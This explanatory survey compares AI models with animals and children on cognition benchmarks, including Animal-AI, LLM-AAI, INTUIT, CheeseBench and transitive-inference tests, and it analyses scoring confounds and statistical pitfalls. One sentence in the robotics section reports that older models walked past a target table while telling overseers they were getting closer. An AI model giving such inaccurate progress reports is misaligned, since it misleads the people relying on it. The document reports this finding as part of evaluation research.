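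Points drain away because time has a cost. As Voudouris, Slater and colleagues (2025), in *The Animal-AI Environment*, explain, an agent with a limit of *T* time steps loses 1/*T* of a point at each step. If it collects rewards worth *R* and finishes after *n* steps, without touching an orange patch, its score is

score = *R* − *n*/*T*

An agent scores 0.5 if it takes half the available time to reach a single reward worth 1 point. Each test has a pass mark, which an agent can usually reach by collecting all the food it can get within the time limit.

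The standard set of tests, the Animal-AI Testbed, has 300 tasks across ten levels. Each task has three variants, for a total of 900.

| Level | What the agent has to do | Related animal tests |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Food retrieval | Reach rewards in an open arena | None, since researchers assume an animal can feed itself |
| 2. Preferences | Choose the best of several visible rewards | Y-shaped mazes, delayed gratification |
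| 3. Static obstacles | Get around or over walls, ramps and tunnels | Detour tasks, escape boxes |
| 4. Avoidance | Reach rewards without touching danger zones | Y-shaped mazes |
| 5. Spatial reasoning and support | Work out where an unseen reward must be, or knock one off a ledge | Mazes with several arms, support tasks |
| 6. Generalisation | Repeat earlier tasks in new colours | Controls that vary the colours |
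| 7. Internal modelling | Repeat earlier tasks while the lights go on and off | Mazes in the dark |
| 8. Object permanence and working memory | Find rewards that have gone behind something | Hidden-object searches |
| 9. Numerosity | Choose the larger number of rewards | Number discrimination |
| 10. Causal reasoning | Use other objects to get at a reward | Trap-tubes, tool choice |

### The 2019 competition

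The testbed began as a set of secret tests for a competition, the Animal-AI Olympics, which attracted over 60 entries. According to *The Animal-AI Testbed and Competition* (Crosby, Beyret and colleagues, 2020), teams had four months to train an agent and could build any practice arena from the standard objects. They knew little about the tests, and when they submitted an agent they learned only how many tests it had passed. The organisers wanted each test to be new to the agent, because animal researchers often count only a subject's first experience of a problem.

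The organisers also wrote a simple program for comparison. It added up the colours of rewards and dangers in the left and right halves of the image, then steered towards the rewards and away from the dangers. The table shows the percentage of tests passed in nine of the organisers' 12 categories, which differ slightly from the ten levels. The average covers only the entries that beat the simple program overall.

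| | Simple program | Average entry | Best entry in the category |
|---|---|---|---|
| Introductory tasks | 56.7 | 61.0 | 75.6 |
| Y-shaped mazes | 72.5 | 76.3 | 88.4 |
| Detours | 0.0 | 17.5 | 31.1 |
| Spatial elimination | 0.0 | 14.3 | 25.9 |
| Support and gravity | 40.7 | 30.6 | 44.4 |
| Object permanence | 0.0 | 8.0 | 25.6 |
| Numerosity | 41.1 | 40.7 | 50.0 |
| Tool use | 0.8 | 3.4 | 9.5 |
| Lights going on and off | 28.9 | 40.5 | 57.8 |

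The simple program failed every detour task because it could not move away from food to reach it. It did as well as the average trained agent on the numerosity tasks. The side with more food also has more of the right colour, so an agent can pass many of these tests without counting. A numerosity score around 40% is therefore not evidence that an agent has a sense of number.

Most entries used reinforcement learning. The winning agent's developer trained it in hand-designed arenas and gave it a small bonus for moving upwards, so it learned to seek out ramps. That habit helps in any test where a ramp leads to the food, whether or not the agent represents where the ramp goes.

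### Children play the same tests

The organisers' assumption that people would find the tests easy needed checking, because a task that is simple in a laboratory may be awkward on a screen. In *Direct Human-AI Comparison in the Animal-AI Environment*, Voudouris, Crosby and colleagues (2022) turned 40 of the tasks, four from each level, into a browser game for children aged six to ten. Fifty-nine children finished all 40. The researchers excluded seven who failed most of level 1, some of whom may have had browser trouble, and applied the same rule to the competition agents, leaving 30 agents.

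The children earned 61% of the available points on average and the agents earned 34%. The two groups did not differ significantly on levels 1 and 2, but the children did better on all the other levels. At least six children passed each task, so every task was possible for a human player, although most children did poorly on tool use. The children had the advantages of watching a two-minute video, practising as often as they wished and having twice as long per task as the agents, to allow for their slower reactions.

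The two groups also had difficulty with different levels. The children's scores fell steadily from level 1 to level 10, but the agents' scores showed no significant trend. The agents did especially badly on level 3, which introduces obstacles, and level 6, which changes the colours. In one comparison, they scored far lower on a simple task of reaching a reward when the walls and floor had unusual colours. The colours should not matter, so Voudouris and colleagues suspected that the agents relied on shortcuts learned in training.

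*The Animal-AI Environment* (2023), a preprint on a later version of the software, reports that the top levels (8, 9 and 10) remained difficult for children and for every agent tested, including newer RL agents.

### Connecting language models to the arena

Mecattaf, Slater and colleagues (2024), in *A Little Less Conversation, a Little More Action, Please*, were the first to test language models in Animal-AI. They wanted to measure whether a model can use what it knows about objects, which a written question does not require. Their system, LLM-AAI, sends the model an image with its current health, a running total that rises when it collects a reward. The model replies with a short script made up of three commands:

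- **Go** moves the agent a given number of units forwards or backwards.
- **Turn** rotates it a given number of degrees to the right or left.
- **Think** lets the model write down its reasoning and has no effect on the arena.

The program runs the script, takes a new picture and adds it to the conversation, so the model has access to everything that has happened in the current test.

The researchers chose this scheme as a compromise. Asking a model for a decision on every frame would have cost too much. Ready-made functions such as "go to the ball" would have been cheaper, but they would have removed some of the reasoning that the test is meant to measure.

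Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro each played the children's 40 tasks without any special training for the arena. A long prompt explained the commands, described the objects and gave advice on strategy. The models' behaviour varied even on the least random setting, so the researchers ran each task three times, giving 12 trials per model on each level. They compared the results with those of all 59 children and the ten best competition agents.

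### Results by level

The models succeeded mostly on the first two levels, where they passed some of the food retrieval and preference trials. On later levels, they passed only an occasional trial on levels 5, 6 and 8. They did about as well as the competition agents on levels 3, 8, 9 and 10, but both groups passed very few of those trials. The models did not outperform the agents on any level.

The children did better than the models throughout. The gap was least clear on levels 4, 5, 9 and 10, where the models scored very low and at least a quarter of the children did no better than some of the models.

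A second experiment tested whether the models had just needed a better introduction. The researchers added a worked example to the prompt, to match the children's video. It showed an expert moving through a practice arena, with a picture at each step, the command that followed and often a reason for it. The experiment used only the first three levels because scores on the later ones were too low to be informative.

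| Effect of the worked example | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Slightly worse | Better | No change |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | No change | Worse | Worse |
| GPT-4o | No change | Better | Better |

Three scores rose, three fell and three stayed the same, a pattern consistent with chance. With 12 trials per level, one extra pass raises a score by about 8 percentage points. The most promising change was on level 3, where GPT-4o reached the upper range of the competition agents' scores and the lower range of the children's.

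The example replaced the video but not the practice rounds, where a child can find out how far the agent moves by holding down an arrow key. A model has to infer this from pairs of pictures in a record of someone else's moves.

### How a model can miss a ball it has found

A model could fail at LLM-AAI without misunderstanding objects. Suppose that, in an episode that follows LLM-AAI's rules, the arena is empty except for a green ball one unit wide, 20 units away and 105° to the agent's right. The prompt includes an instruction to make only one movement per script.

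1. The model cannot see a ball, reasons that it may be behind the agent, and sends Turn(180). The agent swings past the ball, but the model gets a picture only at the end of the turn, and that shows an empty stretch of fence. The ball is now 75° to the left.
2. The model sends Turn(-90) to check that side. The ball comes into view, 15° to the right of centre.
3. The model needs a turn of 15°. The prompt forbids turns of less than 25°, so it sends Turn(25). The software rounds turns down to a multiple of 6°, which the prompt does not mention, so the agent turns 24°. The ball is now 9° to the left.
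4. The prompt also advises going further than the estimated distance, to be sure of passing through the ball. The model sends Go(25), misses the ball and stops beyond it. The new picture shows no ball.

The distance by which the agent's centre misses the ball's centre depends on the distance to the ball, *d*, and the error in the agent's heading, *θ*:

miss = *d* × sin *θ*

Here the miss is 20 × sin 9°, or about 3.1 units. The agent and the ball are each one unit wide, so they touch only if the miss is less than one unit. Even if the model had output exactly 15° despite the advice, rounding would have reduced it to 12°, leaving a 3° error and a miss of 1.05 units.

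The prompt recommends covering a long distance in two stages and checking the aim in between, and a careful model can make a small correction by turning 30° one way and 24° back. But each of these moves uses up a script, and the researchers allowed at most 30 per test to limit costs. Children and RL agents had no such limit. They could act at every time step and see the result at once, so a child whose aim was 9° off would notice the ball drifting to one side and tap an arrow key.

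Mecattaf and colleagues describe the same problems in real trials. A half-turn could take the agent past a goal without the model receiving a picture of it. Often the agent was almost lined up with the goal, narrowly missed it, and had to turn round and try again. The limit on scripts hurt the models most in arenas that had many rewards or required fine adjustments. The models also started every arena afresh, because keeping all 40 in one conversation would have been too expensive, while the children could use what they had learned in earlier ones.

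### What scores near zero leave open

Scores on most of the later levels show a floor effect, meaning that they are so low that real differences between subjects cannot show. Suppose a model fails all 12 trials on a level. If it could really pass a share *p* of such trials, and the trials were independent, the probability of 12 failures would be

(1 − *p*)<sup>12</sup>

This probability drops below 5% only when *p* is above about 22%. But the 12 trials are three attempts at each of four tasks, and a model that fails a task once will often fail it again in the same way. If only the four tasks count as independent, *p* could be as high as 53%. Twelve failures are therefore weak evidence about how a model would do on the other tasks at that level.

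Because of the floor effect, we also cannot tell which ability was missing. A model that can seldom get around a wall on level 3 will seldom reach a reward behind a wall on level 8, whatever it remembers about the reward. Level 10 also requires pushing a heavy block in the right direction with the same coarse commands. Equal scores on these levels do not show that language models and RL agents are equally able.

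Levels 1 and 2 are easier to interpret. The models passed some of these trials, which shows that they could recognise a reward in the picture, write valid scripts and reach a goal, and that the connection between model and arena worked. Their decline on level 3 could come from difficulty planning a route around obstacles. It could also come from difficulty steering, because a detour takes more moves than a straight line and each move can go wrong.

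The comparison with children is sound as a measure of performance. Three leading models of 2024, playing through this interface without practice, did much worse than children aged six to ten. Mecattaf and colleagues conclude that the models "may lack" human physical common sense. They acknowledge that on some tasks, controlling the agent may be harder than the problem the task is meant to test. They recommend following up with the dedicated object permanence battery, whose visible-reward controls would help to separate poor memory from poor steering.

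### The same abilities tested in stories

In 2025, members of the same Cambridge group used short stories instead. *INTUIT*, by Prunty, O'Flynn and colleagues, tests physical and social intuition with stories that are each followed by a question and four possible answers. In one story, somebody either drops a glass ornament or puts it down gently, and the reader has to predict what happens to it. The rest of the story and the answers stay the same, so the gentle version serves as a control.

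Experts wrote 24 templates without help from language models. A program then varied the names, places and objects to produce 5,760 versions, so the exact wording is unlikely to have appeared in a model's training data. Some versions give the key fact directly ("the glass ornament was very fragile"), while others surround it with irrelevant details. Half of the design concerns people, and some stories combine both halves by adding a question about whether the ornament's owner will be upset.

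The researchers tested 147 adults and four OpenAI models: GPT-4o, two smaller models and o3-mini, a small model that reasons before it answers. On stories with a single inference, people got about 86% right in the control versions. Across both the control versions and the others, GPT-4o was about 3 percentage points behind people, and the other three models were roughly 9 to 15 points behind.

All four models dropped a further 10 to 25 points relative to people when the answer depended on what an object does, and by a similar amount in stories about what somebody intends. They did better relative to people in stories about feelings. On the harder stories with two inferences, GPT-4o matched people overall, mainly because of the control questions.

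INTUIT also tests whether a subject understood the story and has the background knowledge needed to answer. Every model scored 96% on questions about what the story said. On questions of background knowledge, such as which objects are fragile, GPT-4o scored 59%, the lowest of the four. This is odd because GPT-4o did nearly as well as people on stories that depend on such knowledge. Prunty and colleagues treat this pattern as a possible sign that a test is not measuring what it should, because the model may be getting the right answer without using that knowledge.

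### What words remove and what they add

GPT-4o did almost as well as adults in the stories and much worse than children in the arena. This gap is consistent with the different demands of the two tests, but it does not measure the effect of the interface, because the tests also had different content and different human participants.

Like the written tool problems, the stories name the relevant objects and list possible answers that always include the right one. In the arena, a model has to detect for itself that a wall is transparent or that a block will move. The stories also remove the need to aim, move and judge distances, and they require one decision instead of up to 30.

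Presenting a task in words adds further demands. People had to read closely, since an answer could depend on whether a character was "watching" or "looking away", and Prunty and colleagues suggest that people might have done better with pictures or video. Models have had far more practice with this kind of text, but small surface changes still affected them. GPT-4o's score fell by about 6 points when the researchers introduced many misspellings and 5 when they scattered capital letters through the text, although neither changed what happened in the story. Multiple-choice answers can also contain accidental clues.

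Prunty and colleagues regard their results as probably an upper bound on the models' abilities, and warn that tests with images or movement may underestimate a model by mixing reasoning with other demands. We could conclude that a model's real ability lies between its scores in the stories and the arena only if both tests measured the same thing. But knowing that dropped glass breaks is different from knowing how to get around a wall, and a model could be good at one and bad at the other.

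*DeepPHY* (2025), a benchmark in which VLMs act on simulated physical scenes, found the same gap between words and action. The models could describe physical events but struggled to use that knowledge to predict and control them. Here too, the cause could be either shallow knowledge or difficulty with the controls.

Having to act does not always hold language models back. *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation*, a 2026 study by several of the same researchers (Slater, Mecattaf and colleagues), tested whether models could make a character believe something by moving objects between rooms and telling characters where to go. GPT-5 succeeded on about 80% of 600 tasks and was the only one of six models to beat the human participants. The tasks tested social reasoning, so the results provide little evidence about physical common sense, but they show that a language model can plan and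 act well when each action is a complete move and requires no aiming.

### Newer models with a camera and a compass

No one appears to have published Animal-AI results for newer language models, so the 2024 results remain the only ones. The closest current evidence is *Claude plays robotics* (Berman, Ilie and colleagues, July 2026), an Anthropic study in which language models steered a simulated four-legged robot while a separately trained controller moved its legs. The model received pictures from a forward-facing camera and sent commands for walking and turning speed.

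Several of the 11 tasks resemble Animal-AI levels. In one, the robot had to find a red ball hidden behind barriers in a walled arena. In others, it had to get through a maze or reach a visible goal when invisible walls blocked the direct path. On a combined scale from 0 to 100, Claude Opus 4.6 scored between 38 and 40, depending on how much reasoning it could do. Claude Mythos Preview, a newer model, reached 54 at its highest reasoning setting. These scores can't be compared with Animal-AI pass rates, but they show clear progress between model generations on this kind of task.

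Progress was uneven across tasks. Claude Opus 4.7 did 24 points better than Opus 4.6 at noticing from a picture that a turn had fallen short and correcting it, the skill needed in the made-up episode. But it scored only 3% on the invisible walls, down from 15%.

The researchers also varied what the model received. Adding a crosshair to the picture or colours to show distance made little difference. A compass that gave the robot's heading in degrees improved the score of every configuration they tried. Berman and colleagues conclude that the main difficulty was keeping track of where the robot was. The models in LLM-AAI had no compass and had to add up their own turns, without knowing that the software was rounding them. Some of their failures might therefore have disappeared if each picture had come with a heading in degrees.

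Practice also helped in a task where the model had no camera and had to plan the whole route from a map before the robot set off. Models improved after a few practice runs on the same L-shaped hallway, and Mythos Preview did well after one. On a longer course, neither Mythos Preview nor Opus 4.7 ever finished, even after 20 practice runs.

Models still made steering errors when they controlled a real robot. The researchers asked them to walk the robot to a table marked with a large blue X. Older models often drifted to one side and walked past the table while reporting that they were getting closer. Grok 4.1 Fast, a model from xAI, headed for the table's reflection in a glass door. No model completed a full loop of the office corridors, partly because models turned too far or not far enough and then set off in the wrong direction.

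As another way to separate steering from reasoning, Mecattaf and colleagues proposed training a language model on simple navigation until it could control the agent reliably, and only then giving it the harder levels. Later work suggests that such training may teach only steering. In *Can Vision Language Models Learn Intuitive Physics from Interaction?*, Schulze Buschoff, Voudouris and colleagues (2026) trained VLMs by letting them act in a simulated environment and rewarding success. The models improved at the task they practised but not reliably at related tasks, even ones that looked similar and obeyed the same physical principles. If the same holds in Animal-AI, practice at reaching a ball in an open arena would not by itself teach a model to get around a wall. That would make the proposed experiment more useful, because if scores on the harder levels rose, it would be unlikely that the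 training had taught reasoning as well as steering.

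## CheeseBench and rodent experiments rendered as text

CheeseBench draws laboratory experiments on rats and mice as grids of text characters, which a language model crosses square by square. Unlike in Animal-AI, the model doesn't have to interpret a camera view or aim at its target. Zacharie Bugaud of the Astera Institute published *CheeseBench* in April 2026 with results for six open-weight models, and concluded that they did much worse than rodents. A revised version added commercial models, and the best of them scored above the rodent figure.

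### Nine experiments and one prompt

The rodent figures below are Bugaud's estimates of how often a trained animal succeeds. Their average is 78.9%.

| Experiment | What the animal has to do | Rodent estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Morris water maze | Find a platform hidden under water, using landmarks | 85% |
| Barnes maze | Find the one escape hole among decoys | 80% |
| Star maze | Reach the goal along the right corridor | 80% |
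| T-maze | Choose the correct arm of a T | 80% |
| Radial arm maze | Collect food from four of eight arms without revisiting any | 70% |
| Delayed non-match to sample | After a delay, choose the option that was not there before | 80% |
| Operant chamber | Press the lever that produces food | 90% |
| Shuttle box | Change compartments when a signal warns of a shock | 70% |
| Conditioned place preference | Spend more time in the chamber where it got a reward | 75% |

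The model gets the same system prompt for all nine tasks. According to the software page for *CheeseBench*, the prompt begins "You are an embodied agent placed in a behavioral experiment" and gives the model one goal, to maximize reward. It explains the map symbols and the four actions: move forward, rotate left, rotate right and stay. It does not mention platforms, levers, food or shocks, so the model has to work out what to do from a reward number.

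The prompt contains some general advice, such as to keep track of position, test hypotheses and repeat whatever earned a positive reward. Repeating rewarded actions works in the operant chamber, but it is a bad strategy in the radial arm maze, where an arm is empty once the animal has eaten the food there, and in the non-match task, where the correct choice is the option the animal did not see earlier.

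Each reply contains up to eight actions and a note of up to 500 characters, which serves as the model's notepad. The program runs all the actions before it sends a new map. It keeps the maps from the last five turns in the prompt, along with the actions that followed each one, so the model loses older information unless it wrote it in the notepad.

### The radial arm maze

The real maze has a central platform with eight arms. Each arm ends in a food container that the animal cannot see into from the centre, as *Methods to Identify Cognitive Alterations from Animals to Humans* describes. After inspecting one arm, the animal must return to the centre before trying another.

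Putting food in only four of the arms lets researchers separate two kinds of memory. Reference memory covers which arms contain food, which stays the same across trials. Working memory covers which arms the animal has already visited in the current trial, information it can't use in the next one. According to *PKMζ Maintains Spatial, Instrumental, and Classically Conditioned Long-Term Memories*, rats with damage to the hippocampus, a brain area important for memory, make more working memory errors in this maze but not more reference memory errors. In that study, the experimenters wiped the maze with alcohol between trials and rotated it by 90° every day to discourage the rats from relying on smells or marks inside it.

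Reference memory alone is not much help. Suppose a rat knows exactly which four arms have food but forgets where it has been, and so picks one of the four at random each time. Its chance of emptying all four without a repeat is

4/4 × 3/4 × 2/4 × 1/4 ≈ 9.4%

In CheeseBench, a trial might go like this:

1. The model receives a map of eight corridors around a centre, with an arrow for its own position and heading.
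2. It sends a series of forward moves into one corridor. If there is food at the end, it gets a reward.
3. It turns the arrow around, goes back to the centre and picks another corridor.
4. After several arms, its first visits have dropped out of the five-turn history, and it has to rely on its notes.

A trial can last 400 steps, and Bugaud estimates that the model must keep track of its visits for more than 20 of them. The notepad is big enough for this, since a list of eight arms, each marked "eaten", "empty" or "new", takes well under 200 characters. A model that goes back to an empty arm has therefore probably written a wrong note or failed to use a correct one. The reward number is little help, because it includes no explicit penalty for a revisit.

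### The shuttle box

In *Long-term moderate treadmill exercise promotes stress-coping strategies in male and female rats*, Lalanza, Sanchez-Roige and colleagues (2015) placed rats in a box with two compartments joined by a small opening. A light and a tone came on for 10 seconds, and then a mild electric shock ran through the floor for up to 20 seconds. A rat could avoid the shock by crossing to the other compartment during the signal, or cut it short by crossing later. Each rat had 30 trials a day for five days.

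CheeseBench replaces the light and tone with a signal in the text and the shock with a negative reward. The model has no reason to change compartments when it first gets the signal. It has to connect the signal with the negative reward, then learn that it can avoid this by changing compartments. Sending actions in batches makes this harder, because if the signal begins while eight actions are running, the model sees it only when the batch ends, which may be too late to respond.

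The task requires very little understanding. Bugaud also tested a simple RL agent that keeps a table of how well each action has worked in each situation. It avoided the penalty in 100% of shuttle box trials and succeeded in 98% of operant chamber trials, but scored zero on every spatial task. Its overall average of 31.2% was about the same as a random agent's, so the average alone doesn't show that it mastered two tasks.

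### Scores under the revised scoring

The first version of the study used only a top-down map of the whole apparatus. The revision adds two other text views, one cropped and centred on the agent and one that imitates a 3D view with shaded blocks. For each task, the revision counts only the result from the view in which the model did best.

| | Best of three views | Top-down map only (first version) |
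|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 86.7% | – |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 82.2% | – |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 82.2% | – |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 81.1% | – |
| Rodent estimate | 78.9% | 78.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 75.6% | – |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 70.0% | – |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 68.0% | 52.6% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 64.7% | 48.0% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 58.5% | 49.3% |
| GPT-4.1 | 55.6% | – |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 51.5% | 25.9% |
| Phi-4-Multimodal-14B | 47.5% | 37.1% |
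| InternVL2.5-8B | 38.6% | 21.9% |
| Random agent | 38.0% | 32.1% |

The Qwen, Phi and InternVL rows are open-weight models, and the number before "B" in a model's name is its size in billions of parameters. GPT-4.1 had only three trials per task and view because it was expensive to run, so its low score is weak evidence.

The radial arm maze separated the models most clearly. No open-weight model got more than 10% of trials right, while Claude Opus 4.6 got 90% and Opus 4.7 got 100%.

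The ranking of the models reversed on the shuttle box task. Qwen2.5-VL-32B avoided the penalty in 95% of trials, while most of the commercial models did so in only 10–40%, and the best of them, Claude Haiku 4.5, in 60%. Bugaud suggests that stronger models are more cautious about acting early on when the reward is noisy, but has not tested this.

The commercial models had only ten trials per view, which is very few for learning avoidance. Lalanza and colleagues' rats needed an average of 29 to 79 trials, depending on the group, before they avoided eight shocks in a row, so a rat scored on its first ten trials would also have scored poorly. But the short run does not explain why the commercial models did worse than Qwen. Qwen failed only two of its 40 trials, a score of 95%, so it must have succeeded in at least eight of its first ten.

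Qwen may have learned quickly, or it may have moved around so much that it often changed compartments at the right time. To separate these possibilities in rats, Lalanza and colleagues also counted crossings between trials, when there was no signal. Female rats avoided more shocks than males but also crossed more often between trials, so part of their advantage may have come from being more active. The same count for Qwen would show whether it was responding to the signal.

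### Why one small model ranged from 20% to 57%

Bugaud reran the benchmark with Qwen2.5-VL-7B and changed one interface setting at a time, using the top-down map and 15 trials per task.

| Setting | Overall success |
|---|---|
| Earlier turns kept in the prompt | 1: 57.0%; 3: 46.7%; 5 (default): 31.1%; 10: 26.7% |
| Most actions per reply | 1: 28.9%; 4: 51.9%; 8 (default): 45.9%; 16: 20.0% |
| Prompt | Default: 46.7%; shortened: 35.6%; chain-of-thought: 31.9%; with worked examples: 29.6% |

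A longer history gives the model more information, but most of it is out of date. Ten old maps show where the agent used to be, and a small model may have trouble picking out what still matters. With only one earlier turn in its history, the model has to depend on its own notes, which are shorter and perhaps easier to use.

At 16 actions per reply, the model commits to a long route without seeing the result of any move. One wrong rotation near the start can send the remaining moves into a wall. At this setting the model scored 20.0%, well below the random agent's 32.1% on the same map.

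The poor result with one action per reply is harder to explain, because the model then gets a new map after every move. One possible reason is that the history covers fewer actions. Five turns cover up to 40 actions at eight per reply, but only five at one per reply. This cannot be the whole explanation, because the model did best with one earlier turn, which covers at most eight actions.

Bugaud suggests that chain-of-thought prompting may have filled the prompt with reasoning that crowded out useful observations, and that the worked examples may have led the model to copy routes that did not fit the new maze. No further experiment tested these guesses.

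Some of the variation is noise. Each series included a run with the default settings of five earlier turns, eight actions and the standard prompt, and these nominally identical runs scored 31.1%, 45.9% and 46.7%. Each run has 135 trials, 15 on each of nine tasks. If the trials were independent, chance would rarely produce a gap of more than about 12 points between two runs, but the largest gap was almost 16. The trials are probably not independent, because a model that writes down a wrong theory can keep acting on it.

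A difference of about 16 points is therefore too small to attribute to the interface, so the 15-point difference with chain-of-thought doesn't show that chain-of-thought hurts. Keeping one earlier turn instead of ten made a difference of 30 points, and sending four actions instead of 16 made a difference of 32. These larger effects are more likely to be real, although Bugaud ran each condition only once.

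### Where the rodent figures come from

The rodents were not tested on the CheeseBench tasks. Researchers usually report how long a mouse takes to reach the platform, or how many wrong holes it tries, rather than a success rate. Bugaud converted each measure into a pass or fail, then used the shape of published learning curves to estimate how often an animal would pass at the end of its training. CheeseBench calls the results "order-of-magnitude reference points". The figure for the non-match task is the 80% pass mark from the rodent protocol, not an estimate of average performance.

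The software page for *CheeseBench* lists the same nine percentages as the paper's appendix but cites different studies for five of them. For the shuttle box, the appendix cites Lalanza and colleagues for its 70% estimate. That figure matches their result for male rats that had exercised on a treadmill for 32 weeks, which avoided the shock in an average of 105.6 out of 150 trials. Sedentary males avoided it in an average of 79.6 trials (53%).

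That 70% is also an average over all five days, including the early trials when the rats were still learning. By the third day, the exercised males were avoiding about 25 of 30 shocks (82%), and by the fourth, every group of females was avoiding 27 to 29. A figure for trained rats should therefore be between 82% and 97%. Correcting this error would raise the nine-task average by only one to three points, but the other eight estimates could also be too high or too low.

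### Whether Claude Opus 4.7 outperformed rodents

Opus 4.7's score of 86.7% is 78 successes in 90 trials, counting ten trials for each task in its best view. The rodent estimate is equivalent to 71 successes in 90. The model's lead of seven trials is small, and several features of the comparison could have produced it or hidden a larger one.

Taking the best of three views inflates a score even if the views make no difference, because it picks out lucky runs. If a model's true success rate is *p* in every view and it has *n* trials in each, its best result will average roughly

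*p* + 0.85 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*)

A model with a true success rate of 50% would score about 63% with ten trials per view and 56% with 50. The inflation is smaller for tasks that a model nearly always passes or fails. The random agent's score rose from 32.1% to 38.0% between the two versions, which gives a rough idea of the size of the effect because the agent ignores the map and cannot benefit from a different view. Bugaud reports that using only the top-down map lowers scores by about 5 to 15 points, which would put Opus 4.7 between 72% and 82%.

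The top-down map also shows information that the animals had to discover. A mouse in the Morris water maze cannot see the platform and has to learn where it is from landmarks around the pool. CheeseBench marks the platform with a visible symbol on the map, so a short program that looks for goal symbols and walks to them solves the task every time. The star maze also has a visible goal marker. A model can pass both tasks by reading the map, which is a different skill from the one the rodents needed.

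Other differences favour the rodents. The animal figures are meant to represent performance after several sessions of training, while a model's score includes its first attempts, made before it had enough information to identify the task. We can't tell the net effect of these biases without measuring them, so the comparison does not show whether Opus 4.7 is better or worse than a rat.

A fairer comparison would test the animals and the models in versions of the same maze. *Humans and Mice Navigate Mazes Alike* (Guimarães, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compared mice and people this way, in a maze whose corridors repeatedly split in two. The mice had explored it in complete darkness, so the people, who played a virtual version, could see only one and a half squares ahead. In an hour, mice collected an average of 18.6 rewards and people collected 16.4.

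OpenAI's o1-mini, a small reasoning model from 2024, received a text description of what was immediately in front of it, behind it and to each side. It collected no rewards until the researchers added its coordinates and heading. It then collected a few within 600 steps, but fewer than the average mouse or person in a similar time. Those 600 steps took about seven hours and filled the model's input, which limited the experiment. The results are for one old model, but Guimarães and colleagues could compare it with animals that had faced much the same problem.

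### What the radial arm maze result supports

The four highest-ranked models in CheeseBench differ by only five trials out of 90, so their order means little. The gap between Opus 4.7 and the open-weight models in the radial arm maze is too large to dismiss as chance. The open-weight models never got above 10%. A model with a true success rate of two-thirds would have only about a 5% chance of succeeding in all ten trials in at least one of three views, so Opus 4.7's true rate is probably higher than two-thirds.

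The first version of the study described keeping track of visited arms as very difficult for autoregressive models, which write their output one token at a time. Autoregressive models later did it with the same notepad and the same short history, so a failed test can be a poor basis for forecasts.

Bugaud also infers that the interface did not hold the smaller models back. This does not follow, because an interface that works well enough for Opus 4.7 may still seriously hinder a model that is easily confused by old maps. A fairer test of the smaller models would replace the free-form notepad with a ready-made list of arms to tick off, and check whether their scores rise.

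Opus 4.7 may also have succeeded without discovering the rules. The radial arm maze has been in the scientific literature since 1976, and the prompt mentions a behavioural experiment. A model that recognised eight corridors around a centre could recall that some arms contain food and that returning to a visited arm is a waste of time. The success would also be poor evidence of memory if the map marked the food and removed each mark after a visit, because the model could head for the remaining marks. The key to the maps does include a goal symbol. Bugaud could test both possibilities by leaving food off the map and making arms refill after a few steps. A model learning from its rewards should begin to revisit arms, while one relying on published descriptions would keep avoiding them, at least at first.

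## Tests that need no body

A model that fails to reach a ball in Animal-AI may only be bad at steering. Psychologists also study capacities in animals that can be tested without movement or knowledge of physics, so bad steering can't explain a failure on those tests. Two examples are working out a ranking from pairs of items and keeping track of what somebody else knows.

### Seven items in a hidden order

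Transitive inference is concluding that A ranks above C from the facts that A ranks above B and B ranks above C. An animal that always loses to B, and then sees A beat B, could infer that A outranks it too and avoid a fight with A. In the first animal study, squirrel monkeys did about as well as four-year-old children, according to *Transitive inference in humans and rhesus macaques after massed training*. Researchers have since reported some form of the ability in at least 20 species.

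The usual test is the n-term task. The experimenter puts n items, here seven, in a hidden order from A to G. The subject trains only on neighbours (A against B, B against C, and so on to F against G) and earns a reward for choosing the earlier item. The experimenter then presents two items that the subject has never seen together, such as B and F.

Suppose that each training pair appears 10 times.

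| Item | Training pairs | Trials in which it was the correct choice | Value after transfer |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | AB | 10 of 10 | 1.00 |
| B | AB, BC | 10 of 20 | 0.70 |
| C | BC, CD | 10 of 20 | 0.64 |
| D | CD, DE | 10 of 20 | 0.63 |
| E | DE, EF | 10 of 20 | 0.63 |
| F | EF, FG | 10 of 20 | 0.63 |
| G | FG | 0 of 10 | 0.13 |

A subject can choose A over G just by remembering that A was always correct and G never was. This does not work for B and F, since each was correct in half of its trials.

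Simple learning can still favour B, though. According to value transfer theory, which *Comparative Cognition Research Demonstrates the Similarity between Humans and Other Animals* describes, some of the value of the correct item in a pair rubs off on the incorrect one. If *r* is the share of trials in which an item was correct, and *t* is the share of value that transfers, then

*V*(item) = *r* + *t* × *V*(the item ranked just above it)

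The last column of the table uses an invented *t* of 0.2. B has a higher value than F because B appeared alongside A, which always earned a reward. The values of D, E and F are almost equal, so a subject that relies on transfer should find it very hard to choose between D and F.

In other associative models, an item gains value when choosing it pays off and loses value when it doesn't, and training can happen to leave the values in the right order. *Honey bees rely on associative stimulus strength* reports that bees had no preference between B and D in a five-item task, which such a model explains easily. It adds that these models have predicted results in various species but failed in experiments where past rewards had little influence on the subject's choices. An experimenter can separate the two explanations by giving many extra trials of the last pair, so that choosing F has earned far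 more rewards than choosing B. A subject that relies on rewards should then prefer F.

Animals of the same species may also solve a task in different ways. Drake University's *Relational learning* reports that damage to the hippocampus impaired pigeons' performance only if the birds had not been relying on reward values.

### GPT-4o's four scores

*Position*, in which Rane and colleagues set out their five principles, uses transitive inference as its example. In the first experiment, the prompt gave GPT-4o all six neighbouring pairs from a seven-item order, using either "bigger" or ">". The researchers then tested it on every possible pair. In the second experiment, GPT-4o had to learn the order from feedback.

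| Items | How the model got the order | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Animal names, ranked by true size | Stated in the prompt | 97% |
| Strings of random characters | Stated in the prompt | 92% |
| Animal names, with the ranking reversed | Stated in the prompt | 78% |
| Unrelated words | Feedback over 60 trials | 40% |

GPT-4o scored 92% on random strings, which it had no prior information about, so it could combine stated relations. Its lower score on reversed animal names probably comes from a conflict with what it had learned about animals in training. For example, a prompt might include the premise that a mouse is bigger than a horse, and GPT-4o may have relied on the animals' real sizes instead.

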